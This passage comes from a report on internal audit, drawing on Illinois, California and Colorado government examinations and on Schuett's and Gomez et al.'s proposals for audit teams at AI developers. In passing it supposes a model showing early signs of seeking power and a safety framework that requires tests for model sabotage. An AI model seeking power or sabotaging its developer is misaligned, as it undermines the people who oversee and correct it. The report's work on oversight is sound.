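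Whether this harmed his independence depends on what he did. If the managers responsible for each area wrote the replies and he only passed them on, there is little to object to. If he decided which findings to accept or what the department would do about them, he was making management's decisions, and under the IIA's 12-month rule he would have had to wait a year before giving assurance on them. The examination records only that he provided the responses, so it doesn't show a breach. A reviewer could settle this by asking who drafted and approved each reply.

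One of the 26 findings concerned his own team, so it was reasonable for him to answer that one, but the reply was weak. The department said it would "continue to ensure" that the secretary approved audit plans and that auditors completed them, although the examiners had just found that half the audits for fiscal 2021 were incomplete. Managers had blamed a lack of resources, so an estimate of how many more auditors the team needed would have been the most useful thing to include, but the reply gave none. He may have told the secretary the number privately, as the IIA would expect a chief audit executive to tell a board.

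The department's chief internal auditor sent the replies in 2019. In 2021 the chief of staff and a programme manager sent them, although the new chief internal auditor had attended the meeting about the findings. The Illinois Auditor General recorded in 2025 that the chief internal auditor at the state Comptroller's office had also supplied that office's replies, and the office too had a finding about unmet internal audit requirements.

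The Act itself raises a clearer concern about independence. The IIA wants a board to approve the audit plan, but the Act gives approval to the agency's chief executive. A secretary who disliked a proposed audit could leave it out of the plan without a board's agreement. The Auditor General's examiners might notice later that nobody had reviewed a major system for two years. A private AI developer with the same arrangement might have no equivalent outsider to notice the gap.

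### Applying this to model releases

The lessons about records carry over best to an AI developer. Its auditors would need a complete list of model versions, including those only employees can use, and of every change to a safeguard. They could check the list against a source the release team doesn't control, such as logs from the servers that run the models. For each release, they would look for the test results, the approval and its date, and check that whoever proposed the release didn't also approve it.

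Auditors should also check whether senior people sign statements before the supporting work is finished. By 1 May each year, the head of an Illinois agency must certify to the Auditor General whether the agency's financial and administrative controls comply with the Act. For fiscal 2018, the IT department certified that its controls complied, although it hadn't finished evaluating those over purchasing, contracting and leasing. An executive at an AI developer could similarly declare that a model meets the company's safety framework while some required evaluations are still running.

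The closest thing in the Illinois reports to a model release is the launch of a system for the finances, staff records and purchasing of all state agencies. The first agencies moved to it in October 2016, eight months before the department had its own audit division. A state budget document had put the cost at $250 million over five to six years, but actual and projected spending for fiscal 2015 to 2021 came to about $399 million. When examiners checked 15 requests for changes to the system, they found that staff had not always properly completed, tested, approved or documented them. The examiners also entered the same property tag number twice, and the system accepted it. The department resolved this finding by the next examination.

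The examiners didn't say whether any internal auditor had reviewed the system before its launch. An AI developer that copied the Act's two-year cycle could comply while releasing and replacing several models between audits of its release process, so a review before release would matter more. The Act also focuses on public money, so a developer's auditors working under the same rules could spend most of their time on spending controls and never examine a dangerous-capability test.

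Checking a model is harder than checking most of what the Illinois examiners tested. They could tell that the payroll system had the wrong tax rate for one state because they could compare it with the official rate. There is no official figure for how well a new model can break into computer networks, so an auditor has to judge whether the test of that ability was good. Backout plans are also less reliable for some releases, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that outsiders have downloaded.

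The Illinois reports contain little information about the number of auditors. The chief internal auditor and two other internal auditors attended the meeting about the first examination in June 2019, so the team had at least three people then. The team finished eight audits over the two years to June 2020, or about 1.3 per person a year if it had exactly three people throughout. But it may have been larger or smaller for much of that time, and the reports don't show how long the audits took or what other work the auditors did. The department blamed a lack of resources in 2021 and 2023 but didn't publish how many staff it needed, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the shortage was or whether later hiring had ended it.

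## Illinois's shared auditors: one team for several agencies

An organisation with too few auditors can borrow some from another. Several Illinois agencies use auditors from the Department of Central Management Services (CMS), which manages buildings and other services for the rest of the state government. The same auditors also check CMS itself. State examiners first objected to the arrangement in reviews covering 2018 and 2019, and objected again in April 2026.

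### Seven agencies, two without a head of audit

The Illinois Auditor General's *Department of Central Management Services State Compliance Examination* (2026) covers the two years to June 2025. Of its 16 findings, only the one on internal audit was a material weakness. The department (CMS) had agreed to supply auditors to seven agencies that need their own under the Fiscal Control and Internal Auditing Act, which also applies to the state's IT department. The Act requires each of these "designated" agencies to maintain a full-time internal audit programme, and its chief executive must appoint a chief internal auditor.

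Two of the seven, the Illinois Finance Authority and the Department of Agriculture, had no chief internal auditor and relied entirely on CMS. CMS had one, but because of the agreements he didn't work full time on CMS's own audits, so CMS also lacked a full-time programme.

The examiners also objected to missing approvals and inconsistent terms on cost:

| Agency | Chief internal auditor | Governor's approval | Terms on cost |
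|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Authority | None | Missing | CMS pays all expenses |
| Agriculture | None | Missing | CMS may use the agency's payroll funds |
| Corrections | No objection | Missing | Agency supports payroll if CMS hires more than two full-time staff |
| Financial and Professional Regulation | No objection | Missing | CMS may use the agency's payroll funds |
| Human Rights | No objection | Missing | Agency transfers one full-time employee to CMS |
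| Public Health | No objection | No objection | None |
| Veterans' Affairs | No objection | No objection | None |

CMS followed none of these terms and told the examiners that it never charged the agencies. The examiners considered the unused permission to spend other agencies' payroll money risky because it gave away spending authority unnecessarily.

The finding is about who was in charge and who paid, so it doesn't show whether the auditing was good. The examiners didn't report how many auditors CMS had, how many audits they did for each agency, or how many planned audits they left undone.

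The examiners had recommended that CMS refrain from agreements that leave agencies without their own full-time audit teams. CMS accepted the finding but didn't promise to end the arrangement, explaining that it had kept the agreements going to prevent gaps in auditing at agencies that struggled to maintain their own teams. Instead, it rewrote the agreements and was asking the agencies to sign them. In the new text, CMS reminds any agency without a chief internal auditor that it must hire one, and the agency commits to keep trying until it does. The text also states that CMS pays for the service. The Governor's Office saw the proposals and raised no concerns, which may not amount to the formal approval that the examiners wanted.

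CMS also hired an assistant deputy director to handle the other agencies, so that its chief internal auditor could spend all his time on CMS. This may well solve CMS's part of the problem, but Agriculture and the Finance Authority still need heads of audit, and CMS's reply gives no deadline for hiring them. The free service may discourage the two agencies from hiring, since each would have to pay its own chief internal auditor.

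Rewriting the agreements may also not be enough. The Illinois Auditor General's *Audit Advisory* (2019) reports that an agency had responded to an earlier finding of this kind by promising to work with CMS to revise its agreement.

### Pooled, separated and pooled again

Illinois has moved back and forth between separate and shared audit teams for decades. In the 1980s, state agencies were supposed to run their own, but the Illinois Auditor General (1988) found that only 8% of the state's internal audit units fully complied with the law then in force. The legislature replaced that law with the present Act, which took effect in 1990. The new Act required designated agencies to have their own auditors and let other agencies ask CMS to audit them.

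In March 2003, Governor Rod Blagojevich ordered a much larger pool of auditors. The State of Illinois' *Executive Order Number 03-10* (2003) moved internal auditing from all the agencies directly under him into CMS. About 90 auditors and 10 administrative staff from 26 agencies transferred on 1 October that year.

The Illinois General Assembly voted unanimously in 2009 to reverse this, and the change took effect in July 2010. Under the amended Act (*30 ILCS 10/2001*), the chief internal auditors returned to their agencies with five-year terms. An agency could remove its chief internal auditor only for cause, after a hearing before the state's Executive Ethics Commission.

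Some agencies later contracted with CMS again for internal audit. The Department of Insurance did so in January 2018, and examiners found that CMS's chief internal auditor was also acting as chief for seven other agencies. If he had divided a 40-hour week equally, each of the eight would have had five hours of his time.

The Auditor General asked Attorney General Kwame Raoul whether agencies could share a chief internal auditor in this way. Raoul said they could not, in an August 2019 opinion reproduced on a legal website in Ezel's *Can multiple Illinois state agencies share a single chief internal auditor*. He gave "full-time" its ordinary meaning of taking up all of a person's regular working hours. A shared chief might work full time overall, but each agency received only part of that time. The Act also says that each agency's chief executive "shall appoint" a chief internal auditor, and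 Raoul found nothing in it that allowed several agencies to appoint the same person.

One sentence in the Act seemed to support sharing, since it allows CMS to audit agencies "which do not have full-time internal audit programs". Raoul read this as covering only agencies that the Act doesn't require to have a full-time programme, such as the Illinois Racing Board. On any other reading, an agency could avoid the requirement by not setting up a programme.

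The opinion interprets a law and doesn't show that shared auditors do poor work. It also allows CMS to carry out audits when an agency's chief executive asks for them, as long as CMS doesn't replace the agency's own chief internal auditor. The legislature could authorise a fuller merger.

Five of the seven agencies that shared CMS's chief in 2018 still had agreements with CMS in the 2026 examination. Insurance and Labor no longer had agreements, and Public Health and Veterans' Affairs had been added. But the examiners identified only two agencies without their own chief, so several had probably appointed one since the opinion.

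### The case for a shared team

The main argument for pooling is that skilled auditors are scarce. The 26 agencies that lost their auditors in 2003 had averaged between three and four each. A team that small is unlikely to include specialists in computer security, building contracts and federal grants, whereas a pool of 90 could employ several of each and send them where needed. The governor made this argument in the order, and added that agencies were using different audit standards and so couldn't easily learn from one another.

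Vacancies are also less disruptive in a pool. If one member of a three-person team leaves, the agency loses a third of its auditors until it finds a replacement, but a pool can send someone else. CMS defends its agreements largely by citing this kind of continuity.

It is unclear how much money pooling auditors saved. In 2003, the Lincoln Daily News put the savings from the whole executive order at $24.5 million, but the order also merged building management and legal services. Auditing may have accounted for a small part of that.

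Pooling might also make auditors more independent of the managers they check. An auditor employed by CMS doesn't need the goodwill of Agriculture's director to keep a job or get promoted. This matters if government auditors tend to become protectors of their top manager, as Roussy found in Quebec. But the pooled auditors depended on CMS instead. The 2003 order had also put CMS in charge of agencies' buildings, so if an agency was paying too much for a lease, the auditors might have had to criticise their own employer.

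### Military Affairs: a department with its own auditor

A department that employs its own chief internal auditor may still get very little auditing. The Illinois Auditor General's *Department of Military Affairs State Compliance Examination* (2023) found that the department's internal auditors issued no audit reports in the two years to June 2022. The department had no two-year audit plan for fiscal 2021. Its chief internal auditor also did not give the department's head the yearly report required by the Act on how the audit plan was carried out and whether managers had made the recommended changes.

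Managers blamed competing priorities, heavy training requirements and the need to learn state rules. They replied that the chief internal auditor had since completed more than 100 hours of training and that the department had broadened its audit plan. Experienced colleagues in a shared team could have helped with the rules and perhaps carried out some audits in the meantime.

The examiners had first reported a problem with the department's internal auditing in the period to June 2012, soon after the state broke up its pool. The department was probably part of the pool before then, in which case the examiners would have had no separate audit team there to criticise. The timing therefore may not mean that the department managed worse alone.

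The department's weak control of its property also persisted under both arrangements. Examiners have reported it in every examination since 2004. In the 2023 examination, 13 of the 60 pieces of equipment in one test were missing from the department's property list, and the department had no detailed records to support its $472.6 million total for property.

Military Affairs's record shows that hiring a chief internal auditor is not enough to get audits done, though it is only one department and its record may be unusually bad. If the Finance Authority and Agriculture each hired an inexperienced auditor and then ended their agreements with CMS, they would comply with one part of the Act but might get less auditing than before.

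### The case against

A shared auditor knows less about each agency. The Auditor General argued in 2019 that a chief internal auditor develops a deep understanding of how the department works and oversees reviews of major new computer systems before they go into use. Someone who spends five hours a week on an agency might not learn of a new system until staff are already using it, which is too late for such a review.

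Sharing also makes it less clear whom the auditor serves. Under the Act, a chief internal auditor reports directly to the agency's chief executive. A CMS auditor working at Agriculture serves Agriculture's director but has a manager at CMS. If Corrections and Agriculture need the same specialist at the same time, CMS has to choose between them. If Agriculture then misses a high-risk audit, its director can blame CMS, and CMS can reply that Agriculture should have hired its own chief internal auditor.

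On independence, the examiners mainly argue that agencies can end their agreements with CMS too easily. The law protects an agency's own chief internal auditor from dismissal, but the agency can end its CMS agreement at any time and for any reason. A director who expected a damaging report could do so before the auditors finished it.

This is a serious weakness, mainly because an agency that cancelled would lose its auditing altogether. It may not make individual auditors more timid. CMS's auditors would keep their jobs, so they might feel freer to criticise the agency's director than an employee would.

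Neither side has strong evidence, because the examinations don't compare the number or quality of audits that pooled and separate teams completed. But most of the objections concern a shared head of audit, while most of the benefits come from sharing specialists. It seems sensible for each agency to have its own chief internal auditor, who can call on a shared team for skills the agency lacks.

### A parent company's auditors or an outside firm

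An AI developer could be in a similar position to Agriculture. Suppose it belongs to a large technology company whose 60 internal auditors also cover advertising, payroll and data centres. If the parent company ranks risks by their effect on revenue, the auditors may spend almost no time on the developer's model evaluations. The developer's directors could ask how many hours the auditors spent on its evaluations and deployment controls last year, and who is responsible for auditing the developer full time. If nobody is, the developer has the same gap as Agriculture, however large the parent's team is.

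A developer that hires an outside firm has a problem like the one with CMS's agreements. If the chief executive can cancel the contract after learning that a model's release broke the company's safety framework, the firm has a reason to soften its report. The pressure could be greater than at CMS because the firm would lose its fee. The board could reduce this pressure by giving the firm a fixed term of several years and letting only the board end the contract early, for stated reasons. Illinois protects its chief internal auditors in much the same way.

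An organization can use outside auditors and still control the work. According to the Illinois Auditor General's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's staff carried out only 13 of the audits in a cycle that covered 87 agencies. Accounting firms did the rest under the direction of the office's audit managers. A developer could likewise employ its own head of audit and bring in outside specialists, which auditors call co-sourcing.

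Audit skills transfer more easily between Illinois's agencies than between a technology company's businesses. The agencies all pay staff and buy goods under similar rules, so an auditor who has checked payroll at Corrections can do the same at Agriculture. Someone who audits a technology company's advertising business may know little about testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Shared skills are therefore a weak reason for an AI developer to use its parent company's auditors. They are a stronger reason to use a specialist firm that audits several AI developers, since its staff would have seen how others run such tests. But those developers would be competitors with secrets to protect, a problem that Illinois's agencies don't have.

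Another difference is that a parent company may profit from releasing its subsidiary's model, whereas CMS makes no profit if Agriculture hides a failed control. The parent's auditors could be independent of the developer's managers and still feel pressure from the parent's executives. They would need to report to the parent's board, and the developer's directors would also need to see their findings.

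A young developer may have to rely on an outside firm at first, because it has too little work for a full-time head of audit or can't find a suitable one. Its board should set a date for appointing a head of audit, since a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent. In Illinois, for example, Agriculture and the Finance Authority signed their agreements with CMS before the Attorney General's opinion of August 2019, and neither had a chief internal auditor in the two years to June 2025.

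## California and Colorado: late security reviews and unfixed findings

Illinois's IT department may be unusually bad at auditing, but other states have had problems too. In California, a central department that audits other departments' information security fell behind its own schedule. In Colorado, outside auditors checked whether the state's IT office had fixed problems found earlier, and it had fully fixed only a few.

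California's Department of Technology audits peer agencies, and Colorado's auditors are outsiders who report to a legislative committee, so neither case is strictly internal audit. But internal auditors at an AI developer would face the same practical difficulties in finishing planned audits and finding out whether anyone had acted on the results.

### California's audit schedule

The California Department of Technology sets security rules for 108 state bodies under the governor's direct authority. According to the California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Update—Information Security* (2022), the department began a four-year cycle of checks in July 2018 covering the 52 bodies it considered most at risk. Each would get a compliance audit, a narrower follow-up review of its repairs, and two technical tests of its defences, usually run by the California Military Department. The Department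 of Technology would then combine the results into a score from 0 to 4. The other 56 bodies would get one technical test every two years and assess themselves.

The department put 52 bodies in the high-risk group because it estimated that it could audit that many in four years. The next body on the list would therefore be left out however serious its problems. An AI developer's board should ask whether its own list of high-risk units is limited by how many its auditors have time to audit.

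By June 2021, the end of the third year, the department had finished 31 of the 39 audits due (79%), while Illinois's IT department finished only half of its planned audits from fiscal 2018 to 2021. But California's department had produced only 18 of the 39 scores due. It couldn't score nine of the bodies it had audited because the audits had left out some privacy controls. In March 2018, the department had adopted a scoring method that included those controls, but it started auditing that July with an older set of tests. An AI developer's auditors could make the same mistake by working from an old version of its safety framework.

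Some gaps in the schedule arose because some bodies outside the governor's authority declined the department's invitation to take part. Each audit took several months to prepare, so the department couldn't quickly audit another body in their place. It averaged about ten audits a year instead of the planned 13.

The State Auditor reported that the department could do 13 audits and 13 follow-up reviews a year, but did not say how many auditors did them. The state's chief information security officer said the department had no immediate plans to hire more auditors or move staff from other work. He hoped that a new computer system would speed up the audits, but the project had stalled for lack of money.

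### The department's rebuttal

In December 2021, the department replied that it was on track to finish 48 of the 52 audits by the end of the cycle, which it called a "92% success rate". It said the other four bodies claimed to be exempt. It also said it had prioritized pandemic work over compliance audits and had helped carry out 92 rapid security checks as state employees moved to working from home.

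The California State Auditor answered that reaching 48 audits would take 17 in the final year. The department's own audit managers had also said the pandemic hadn't caused them to reschedule any audits.

The 92% was a forecast that counted audits the department hadn't yet done, so the department couldn't use it to refute a finding about missed audits. The rapid checks are a better defence, since they may have reduced risk more than eight further compliance audits would have. But if the department deliberately chose the checks over the audits, it should have had a record of postponing the audits.

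The department and the State Auditor also disagreed about the bodies outside the high-risk group. The State Auditor calculated that the department would need well over a decade to audit all 108. The department called this irrelevant because it had never intended to audit them all, although one of its managers had told the State Auditor that it planned to score every one. Auditing the riskiest bodies first seems reasonable, but it left the department relying partly on the other bodies' self-assessments, which it distrusted.

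A 2020 analysis by the department showed that the 108 bodies had self-assessed only 172 of their nearly 3,300 critical computer systems, or about 5%. The total was unreliable because 17% of the bodies hadn't said how many critical systems they had. The department had also never clearly defined "critical system", so some bodies counted each component of a system and others counted the whole system once. An AI developer's coverage figures could be similarly unreliable if one team listed each misuse filter as a control and another listed all its filters as one control.

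### More audits and slightly better security

The 17 bodies under the governor that the department had scored by June 2021 averaged only 1.3 out of 4. The department rescored 11 of them about a year later. Three had improved slightly, two had the same score and six had got worse.

The department argued that a lower score might reflect tougher audit criteria. That is possible, but one of its managers had said that the scoring method would stay the same throughout the cycle. A stronger explanation is that a year is a short time to find money for repairs and carry them out. The State Auditor accepted that sharp improvements would be unrealistic, but was concerned that some scores had fallen.

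The technical tests are more useful for judging whether checking leads to repairs, because the department kept up with them. State law requires at least 35 a year, and the department met that minimum in 2019 and 2020. Across 135 tests from January 2018 to March 2021, the average score was 54 out of 100, against the Military Department's target of at least 90. The average was 52 in both the first year and the last three months. Different bodies took the tests at different times, so the averages could hide improvement at some of them. But regular testing hadn't brought the state close to the target.

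Unfixed problems also took up auditors' time. The department planned to carry about a third of the 52 bodies into the next cycle because they were still high risk, which would delay audits of bodies it had never examined. Repairs and audits may have competed for money too. In 2021 the department changed how it funded audits and security monitoring so that other departments could keep more of their budgets for repairs.

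In April 2023, the California State Auditor (2023) reported that the department still hadn't taken critical steps to assess whether the bodies had proper safeguards. One remedy was to hire more staff. The California State Auditor's *Report 2022-114 All Recommendation Responses* includes another option, which was to make bodies fix security problems before they started new IT projects. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a rule against selling a new model until the company has fixed the serious faults auditors found in its last release. That would give the product teams a strong reason to help with repairs, but it might also give them a reason to dispute how serious each fault was.

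Such a rule is hard to enforce if the enforcer is too close to the people it checks. The California Department of Technology (CDT) reports to the governor, as do the departments it oversees. According to Industry Insider's *Auditor Faults CDT Over Strategy, Security, Risk*, the State Auditor thought this exposed CDT to "adverse pressures" from those departments. The auditor was criticizing CDT's oversight of IT projects, but CDT's security auditors could face the same pressures.

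The department has since expanded its auditing, and the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-602 Recommendations* lists the recommendation to increase audit capacity as fully implemented. Yet the auditor's *State High Risk Audit Program, Audit Plan*, which covers 2026 and 2027, still describes security at bodies under the governor as below the state's standard. Their average score in July 2025 was 1.6 against a baseline of 2, an improvement on the average in the 2023 audit, according to the auditor's *State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025). More auditing may have contributed, but California also began a five-year programme of required security measures in October 2021, so their effects are hard to separate.

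Legislators may also have had too little information to press for repairs. In 2022 the California State Auditor reported that the department had told legislators how many problems its audits had found, but had generally not given them the security scores. A bill to require a confidential yearly report with the scores didn't become law. The directors of an AI developer could be similarly misled if managers told them how many evaluations the company had run and how many faults it had found, but not whether its safeguards were improving.

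Weak security doesn't seem limited to California or Illinois. In a federal questionnaire for 2020, California's state bodies rated their own security at an average of 4.93 out of 7, compared with 4.88 across all 50 states and a recommended minimum of 5. These ratings may be too high, since the California bodies that the department scored did worse in its audits than in their own answers. The ratings also measure security rather than auditing. Illinois, California and Colorado all have auditors who publish critical reports, which makes their problems unusually visible, so we can't tell from these three states how common missed audits are.

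### Colorado's 71 recommendations

The Governor's Office of Information Technology runs computer systems for most of Colorado's executive agencies. In 2023 an accounting firm working for the State Auditor examined the office's security and made 77 recommendations. A year later, the office reported it hadn't fully implemented 71 of them. In April 2025 the office's head said it would finish them all by 30 June.

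The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Cybersecurity Resiliency* (2026) gives the results of a retest:

| Status on 30 June 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 10 | 14% |
| Partially implemented | 53 | 75% |
| Not implemented | 8 | 11% |

The auditors concluded that the office might not be able to fully meet its legal duty to keep citizens' information safe.

"Partially implemented" covers a wide range of progress. For example, the office had sorted computer systems into four tiers by how much harm an outage would do. The auditors wanted evidence that the agencies using the systems had helped sort them. The office produced a meeting agenda with a 15-minute item on the tiers, but no notes or list of attendees. It had also set up a process for disciplining staff who skipped security training, but couldn't show either that it had disciplined anyone or that everyone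 had done the training. The office had therefore done more work than the 14% suggests, though a disciplinary process adds little if it is never used.

The auditors kept most of the details confidential, but the public report describes 11 of the retested recommendations. The office had reported nine of these as implemented, and the auditors judged that none of the nine was. The office's claims may have been more accurate for the confidential recommendations, which include all ten that the auditors accepted as implemented. Even so, a board that relied on managers to report their own fixes could be badly misled.

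The office also promised to enforce its training rules by December 2023, then by December 2024, and finally reported the work as done by June 2025, 18 months after the original deadline.

### Why the repairs stalled

The Colorado Office of the State Auditor found that some of the work was still in progress, and that the audited office considered other work finished but couldn't document it. The auditors blamed weak internal controls, including the process for tracking recommendations. Unlike the managers in Illinois, they didn't cite a staff shortage.

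A team in the office's security division tracks the recommendations by collecting progress reports and documents from other divisions and passing them to the auditors. The security division also writes many of the policies that the recommendations concern, so the team is partly tracking its own division's fixes. The office made some corrections only after the auditors asked questions. For instance, it updated the glossary for its security policies six months after issuing them, once the auditors had pointed out old and missing terms. The auditors objected that outside auditors shouldn't have to act as part of an organisation's own controls.

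The auditors also made 85 new recommendations, of which the office accepted 18, partly accepted 30 and rejected 37. The office argued that it should focus on reducing the risks that audits reveal rather than on implementing recommendations as such. This is reasonable, because managers may know a better fix than the one an auditor suggests. But they then need to show that their alternative works, and in many of the public cases the office hadn't supplied enough evidence of any fix.

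In 2023 the office agreed to train agency staff and its own IT directors in their security duties. It later decided not to, saying that only its security staff had such duties. But its own policies gave agencies several, such as managing access to systems. When the auditors again recommended the training, the office replied that its new policy didn't require it. The auditors answered that the policy in force during the audit had required it.

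An AI developer could avoid fixing a problem found by an audit in the same way. Suppose its safety framework requires a test for sabotage by the model, and an auditor finds that nobody ran it. If managers remove the requirement from the next version of the framework, the company complies again without having run the test. There may be good reasons for the change, such as a better test. But the auditor should still report that the company breached the version in force at the time, and tell the board who changed the rule and why.

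### Time for repairs and retests

The cases in Colorado and California suggest that organizations need separate capacity for finding faults and fixing them. One audit in Colorado produced enough recommendations to keep the IT office busy for more than two years. If an AI developer's auditors found 60 faults a year and its engineers had time to fix 40, the backlog would grow by 20 a year. Hiring more auditors would probably make it grow faster, but finding more faults could still be useful because engineers could fix the most dangerous ones first.

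Colorado had some problems that more engineers wouldn't have solved. The office said it had no authority to discipline other agencies' staff for skipping security training, while the auditors said state law required it to enforce its policies. An AI developer could have the same dispute if its safety team were responsible for fixing a monitoring gap but only the product team could change the software. Each finding therefore needs a named manager with the power to fix it.

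Auditors need time to retest the repairs that others make. California's department planned as many follow-up reviews as audits each year, although the follow-ups were narrower. An AI developer's audit plan should likewise set aside hours for retesting, or the auditors will have to rely on managers' assurances that a fault is fixed.

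## Two proposals for internal audit at AI developers

State auditors had laws and schedules to work from. An AI developer's internal auditors would have much less to guide them, but two papers propose what they could do. Schuett (2023, revised 2024) argues for having an internal audit team. Gomez and colleagues (December 2025) describe how a developer could set one up, partly to help companies meet the EU Code's commitment on who is responsible for serious risks.

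### Schuett's case

The argument begins with risks that are hard to control. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, people can get around a released model's safeguards, and models spread when others copy or steal them. The methods for assessing these risks are new, so some will be flawed. Based on public information, Schuett thought the leading AI developers had no internal audit team to look for these flaws, no board risk committee and no chief risk officer. He acknowledged that they might have kept such arrangements private or given them other names.

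Schuett expects internal auditors to find practices that don't work. His claim is most convincing where a company has written rules. When he wrote, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if their safeguards were too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so staff have strong reasons to decide that the safeguards are good enough. An auditor could attend their meetings, interview them and read the documents to find out whether they had made a real assessment or only completed the paperwork. The auditor would need no new science to do this, because the framework provides the criteria.

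Schuett's proposal is less convincing where nobody agrees on what good practice is. Schuett suggests that auditors try to forecast later evaluation results from earlier ones to learn how well laboratory tests predict a model's behaviour in real use. This is closer to research than to auditing. If a forecast failed, the auditor might not know whether the evaluation was unreliable or the forecast was poor.

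Security is easier to audit. Auditors could hire outside hackers to probe the company's defences, and check whether its engineers follow published standards for secure software. Schuett cites Steinbart and colleagues (2012), who found that internal audits of IT can improve information security. Other studies he cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better financial results, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

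He also expects the board to get a more accurate view of risk. His example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. After criticism inside and outside the company, some of the directors had to resign. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Written findings from an auditor might have given the directors firmer grounds for their decision, or shown them that they were mistaken. But the directors did act on what they believed and failed because they lacked support, which better information wouldn't necessarily have won them.

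Finally, an audit team could be a safe contact for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the head of research threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't work for the head of research and can take the matter to the board. Sensitive details would stay inside the company.

Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal auditors. The engineer would have to trust the team's independence, which is hard to judge even for people who study it. Schuett also suggests that auditors could advise whistleblowers on their other options, but an auditor employed by the company may be reluctant to recommend going to a regulator. And if the board ignored the warning, the engineer would have revealed their identity without getting the problem addressed. Internal audit seems useful here as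 an extra channel, but it couldn't replace legal protection.

### The limits he concedes

Internal audit can delay model releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods. Repeating the work could have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Schuett argues that such a delay might be in a developer's own interest. His example is Alphabet, whose shares lost 9% of their value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because an audit of dangerous-capability tests probably wouldn't have caught those mistakes. The loss also fell on the company's own shareholders. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer would have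 less reason to accept a delay. Schuett doesn't think society should rely on developers to set up audit teams voluntarily, and he thinks regulation may eventually have to require them.

Senior managers can also capture the team, as Roussy's interviews in Quebec suggest, which is one reason Schuett wants outside auditors as well. The team would depend heavily on managers even to audit well. Schuett takes his conditions for good auditing from Merhout and Havelka (2008), whose work on IT audits found that auditors need enough time, support from senior management, and quick, honest answers from the people under audit. At AI developers he expects pressure to rush, a historical dislike of formal processes, and mistrust between product and safety teams. The auditors would therefore need goodwill from people they may have to embarrass, because a board can give them authority and a budget but can't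 easily make busy researchers explain their tests properly.

The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability, and few people know both AI and internal audit. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. This would help much only if the two groups worked on the same audits. An accountant working alone might not notice that a test was too easy, while an AI expert might notice but not keep the evidence needed to prove it to the board.

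Schuett concludes that these limits don't outweigh the benefits. He doesn't estimate either, or compare internal audit with other uses of the same money. A developer whose engineers, like those at Colorado's IT office, can't keep up with known faults might gain more from hiring engineers. His case is much stronger for a developer whose board can't independently find out whether staff follow the safety framework.

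### Critics of the Three Lines Model

Schuett uses the Three Lines Model to explain where internal audit belongs. He answers the model's critics in one sentence, quoting Davies and Zhivitskaya's view that nobody has yet developed a more carefully articulated system of risk management. Their view could be true even if the model often fails.

*The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes several failures at banks. Banks paid traders mainly for making money, although traders were also supposed to control their own risks. The risk and compliance staff who checked them were often less experienced and less well paid. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Control staff made several inquiries, but he gave false answers and they didn't challenge him hard enough. A developer's safety team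 could similarly accept a researcher's explanation of a strange test result because the researcher knows the model better.

Arndorfer and Minto's most worrying example for an audit team is UBS, a Swiss bank that lost heavily in the American mortgage crisis. Its internal auditors reviewed the desk that traded mortgage derivatives and found weak controls, but they took several months to finish the report, and by then it was too late to be of much use. Arndorfer and Minto also point out that auditors rely on their own judgement of risk to decide what to audit, so inexperienced auditors may examine the wrong things. Inexperience could be a bigger problem at AI developers, where hardly anyone has audited a dangerous-capability test.

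As a remedy, they propose treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line of defence and having them share information with the internal auditors. They warn that poor communication among these groups could cause new problems. AI developers also have less outside supervision than banks do.

Tim Leech, a risk consultant, wants five lines instead of three. Schuett cites an earlier critique that Leech wrote with Hanlon. In The Conference Board's *Rethinking the Traditional “Three Lines of Defense” Risk Management Model* (2019), Leech objected that the model neglected the chief executive and the board. He also thought it gave managers too little responsibility, like a factory that relies on its inspection department to find all the faults. He argued that managers should assess their own risks and report them upwards, and that auditors should tell the board how reliable those reports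 are. In The Conference Board's *The Biggest and Most Dangerous Risk*, he calls the model obsolete and asks why heads of audit haven't told boards that managers lack the skill and motivation to assess risks.

The IIA's 2020 revision met several of these objections, at least on paper. It dropped the word "defence", as Leech had recommended, and made managers responsible for reporting on risk to the board. The IIA now describes the lines as roles rather than departments, and accepts that the board is logically a line too. *The Three Lines Model in Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, counts five lines of accountability in the revised version.

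Leech's approach would be awkward at an AI developer because it would make the researchers who built a model the main judges of its dangers, and Schuett fears that these researchers will play down bad results. The approach could still work if auditors could check the researchers' judgement, but that again requires auditors with rare skills.

Daisley, McGuire and colleagues also defend the model. In *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, they argue that financial firms get poor results because they adopt it half-heartedly. They may be right, but this defence is hard to test, since people can blame almost any failure on poor adoption. The Financial Markets Standards Board had a more mixed view, which Burges Salmon summarises in *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*. The board credited the model with focusing attention on risk management, but thought it had also contributed to duplicated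 work and disputes about accountability.

None of these critics or defenders compares similar companies with and without the model. A developer could hire internal auditors without adopting the rest of the model, but it would still have to make sure they report before decisions are made. At UBS, a sound audit report arrived after the decision.

### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits into three levels and rate each for how quickly its findings go out of date, how much it costs and how far it disrupts releases:

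| Level | Example | Findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can do? | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Would staff notice and stop misuse of the model? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Does the release decision match the real risk? | Slowly | High | Medium |

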